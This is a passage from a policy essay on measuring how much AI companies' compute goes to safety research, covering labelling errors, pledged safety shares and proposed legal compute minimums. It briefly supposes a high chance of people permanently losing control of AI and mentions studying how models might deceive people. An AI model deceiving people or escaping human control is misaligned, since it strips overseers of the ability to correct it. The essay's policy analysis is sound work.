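The share of projects hardly changes, but the highest share of compute is more than five times the lowest. An auditor could check 199 of the 200 projects, find no errors and still be wrong about the company's share of compute by ten percentage points. Correcting a compute share therefore requires sensitivity and specificity measured as fractions of compute, not of projects.

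Under all three rules in the table, each project counts fully or not at all. With *fractional labels*, reviewers would estimate how much of each project was safety research. If they put the dual-benefit projects at 50 percent and the preference training at 20 percent, the company's safety compute would be 3 + 1.5 + 2 = 6.5 units. Individual mistakes then distort the share less. Misjudging the preference training by ten percentage points moves the company's share by one point, whereas giving it the wrong all-or-nothing label moves the share by ten.

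But fractions are harder to check, and a company could exploit them without making any single claim that looked implausible. If it labelled every other project 10 percent safety, it would add 9.4 units to its original 6 and report a share of 15.4 percent. Reviewers might struggle to prove that any particular project deserved zero. All-or-nothing labels are therefore better for enforcing a limit, as Dean and Larsen want to do, while fractions estimate effort better when nobody gains from a high or low figure.

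### Neglected areas and company comparisons

False positives are particularly likely to mislead grantmakers who look for neglected areas. Suppose one area makes up 5 percent of AI research papers and another makes up 0.5 percent. For each area, a classifier correctly identifies 80 percent of the papers that belong and wrongly includes 1 percent of those that don't. The areas will appear to make up about 5 percent and 1.4 percent. The smaller area is a tenth the size of the larger one but will look more than a quarter of its size, so a grantmaker might wrongly decide that it already has enough researchers.

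*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) argues that safety is neglected, based partly on an estimate that it accounts for 1 to 3 percent of AI publications. At a specificity of 99 percent, an apparent share of 1 percent could consist entirely of false positives, while 3 percent would correct to about 2.5 percent. Either correction would strengthen the paper's argument. A classifier that missed most safety papers would weaken it, though safety's share would have to be many times larger to approach the third of research budgets that the paper recommends.

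Comparisons between companies are misleading when the companies make different labelling errors. Suppose two companies each use 10 of their 100 units of research compute for safety, by a common definition. A cautious company labels 7 of those 10 units as safety, plus 1 that doesn't qualify, and reports 8 percent. A generous company labels 9 of the 10, plus 9 that don't qualify, and reports 18 percent. The generous company looks more than twice as committed to safety. Edwards and colleagues recommend using separate error rates for each group when those rates may differ, which here would mean auditing both companies. Correcting both figures with the two companies' average error rates would widen the false gap, to about 3 and 17 percent.

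### A third of research budgets

Bengio and colleagues call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The work they would count includes honesty, robustness, interpretability, reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities, assessing risks to society, and defending against AI-enabled attacks. A funder concerned only with human extinction would exclude some of this work.

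Suppose a company pledges a third of its $900 million research budget to safety, or $300 million. It spends $60 million on alignment and interpretability, $50 million on testing for dangerous capabilities, and $70 million on robustness and bias, for a total of $180 million, or 20 percent of the budget. It also spends $120 million on preference training, which teaches its chatbot to be honest but also to write better code and please customers. If the company counts all of that as safety research, it meets its pledge without starting any new projects.

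The paper gives some grounds for objecting. Bengio and colleagues say that their safety challenges, unlike advancing capabilities, can't be solved just by using more compute to train bigger models. Much of what preference training does for a product would fail that test. But they also say that larger models improve some aspects of robustness, so the work on their list needs to be checked against the same test.

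False negatives matter more with a target this high. If a company spent a third of its budget on safety, staff who label as accurately as the agency's would report only 28.7 percent, and the company would seem to have missed the target even though it had met it.

A target also needs a rule for calculating the share. A source familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team said there was never a clear measure for the 20 percent of compute it was promised (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Better labels would have mattered only after OpenAI had said how much compute it owed the team each year.

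### Minimum shares of compute

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed legal minimums for how AI companies use their compute. One option in its *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to use at least 70 percent to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities research. The safety minimum would start lower, at around 5 percent, so that little damage would result if companies used all of it for capabilities. Regulators would raise it once the research seemed to be producing more safety than capability.

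The group expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, so it proposes a rule that mostly doesn't depend on the distinction. Companies would have to publish the results and code from their safety compute, with limited exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's design. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors would see the full records and could approve more redactions, but would make sure the company published any capabilities progress.

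This replaces a judgement about purpose with a much easier check on whether the work is published. But AI Futures Project warns that companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, and the results might then not apply to their most advanced models. The rule also works only if competitors can use what a company publishes. A technique that needed the company's own secret data would help nobody else, so having to publish it would do little to discourage it.

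The group assumes in its projection that the 25 percent of compute spent on safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent directly on capabilities research. This is a fractional label because it counts a fifth of the safety compute as capabilities work. Capabilities research would effectively have 10 percent of compute, twice its official share. If every safety project had some capability benefit, Dean and Larsen's all-or-nothing rule would raise that share to 30 percent.

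Compute counted toward the minimum for customers also needs careful labelling, because a company could train its next model on the answers its current model gives to customers. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to do this. Dean and Larsen instead list compute used this way separately, and in their example it makes up 2 percent of the total.

Anthropic's estimate of about 6 percent is a share of research compute. Even the starting minimum is 5 percent of all compute, which the company would meet only if research used at least 83 percent or so of its total. Some of the dual-benefit work that the estimate leaves out might also qualify under a rule based on publication.

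### Committing early to a safety share

A government that sets a minimum now does so before anyone knows how well safety research will work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan, examines how much is lost by deciding without that knowledge.

Gan imagines a regulator that divides one company's compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers, starting at 50, 5 and 45 percent. AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating programming to outperforming the best human experts, and people have a 75 percent chance of permanently losing control of it during that time. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project and also tests a 25 percent chance. The regulator wants to lower the risk but can't take too much service away from customers or delay any advance by more than 12 months.

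Half of the safety learning at the starting allocation needs no dedicated compute, because the company learns by studying the models it already runs. The other half has diminishing returns. If s is safety's share of compute, then

speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

Doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. In the main example, the regulator raises safety's share to 14.8 percent by taking compute from customers, and the risk falls from 75 to 58 percent. Spending more of the safety compute early lowers the risk to 51 percent.

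To study early commitment, Gan makes the regulator choose a fixed division that must stay within its limits under 13 assumptions about how safety research works. Gan then compares each result with what the regulator could have achieved if it had known the right assumption in advance. In the ten cases where safety work doesn't advance capabilities, committing early adds at most 0.28 percentage points to the risk. When it does, the increase can reach about 5 to 8 points, depending on the limits and on how much compute customers can use after development ends.

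The larger increase in risk occurs when the regulator sets the safety share too low. If safety research also improves the company's models, customers get better service sooner, which makes up for some of the compute they lost. The regulator could then have chosen a larger safety share, but it didn't know that when it set the share. In one of these cases, the fixed division leaves the risk at 58.7 percent, about 5.4 percentage points higher than necessary.

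Regulators therefore have a reason to find out how much safety work is dual-benefit before they set a minimum. In Gan's main example, knowing this would eliminate the largest loss from committing early, while knowing whether safety research was unproductive would not reduce that loss.

Gan assumes that the regulator can see what all the compute is for and enforce the division, so the model doesn't show that a minimum would still work if compute were mislabelled. If 5 of the 14.8 points labelled safety were really capabilities research, safety learning would be 20 percent faster than at the start by Gan's formula, instead of 36 percent faster, and the mislabelled compute would speed up capabilities. The probabilities are assumptions rather than forecasts, and the model covers a single company and represents its rivals only as a deadline.

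Labels also affect Gan's answer to who should give up compute for safety. When the limit on lost services is tight, capabilities research should give up some compute if it starts with more than about 64 percent of the total. Anthropic's filing for its share sale implies that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, but that figure includes free users and the company's own everyday use of its models. Counting those separately might bring the research share below 64 percent, and customers could then be the better source of compute for safety.

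### Definitions that are too strict

A regulator worried about false positives could count only work that affects nothing but safety. Suppose this rule raised specificity in the agency's database to 99.9 percent but lowered sensitivity to 40 percent. About 94 percent of the projects labelled as safety research would be labelled correctly, so an audit that checked only those projects would find few errors. But the staff would have missed 240 of the 400 safety projects, and the agency would report a safety share of 1.7 percent when the true share is 4 percent.

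If money or legal credit depends on the label, researchers may also stop doing work that the label excludes. Suppose a company must spend 10 percent of its research compute on safety and is choosing between two projects of the same size. One would make its chatbot admit ignorance more often but also plan slightly better. The other is a theoretical study that few people expect to use. A strict rule gives full credit to the study and none to the chatbot project, so the company has a reason to choose the study even if its safety team thinks the chatbot project would prevent more harm.

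A strict limit on capabilities work has a milder effect. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, the chatbot project would count against the limit, but so would any other project that made the chatbot better at planning. A company that already planned to spend that compute on capabilities would lose nothing by choosing the version that also improved honesty. The rule would still discourage a safety team from starting dual-benefit work, because the team would compete with the rest of the company for a fixed amount of compute.

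The AI Futures Project proposes another rule that could hinder safety research. It would bar companies from using a model to help with AI research until some months, perhaps nine, after the model finished training. The group would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse. Without the exemptions, safety researchers could not use the newest models to help them study how those models might deceive people.
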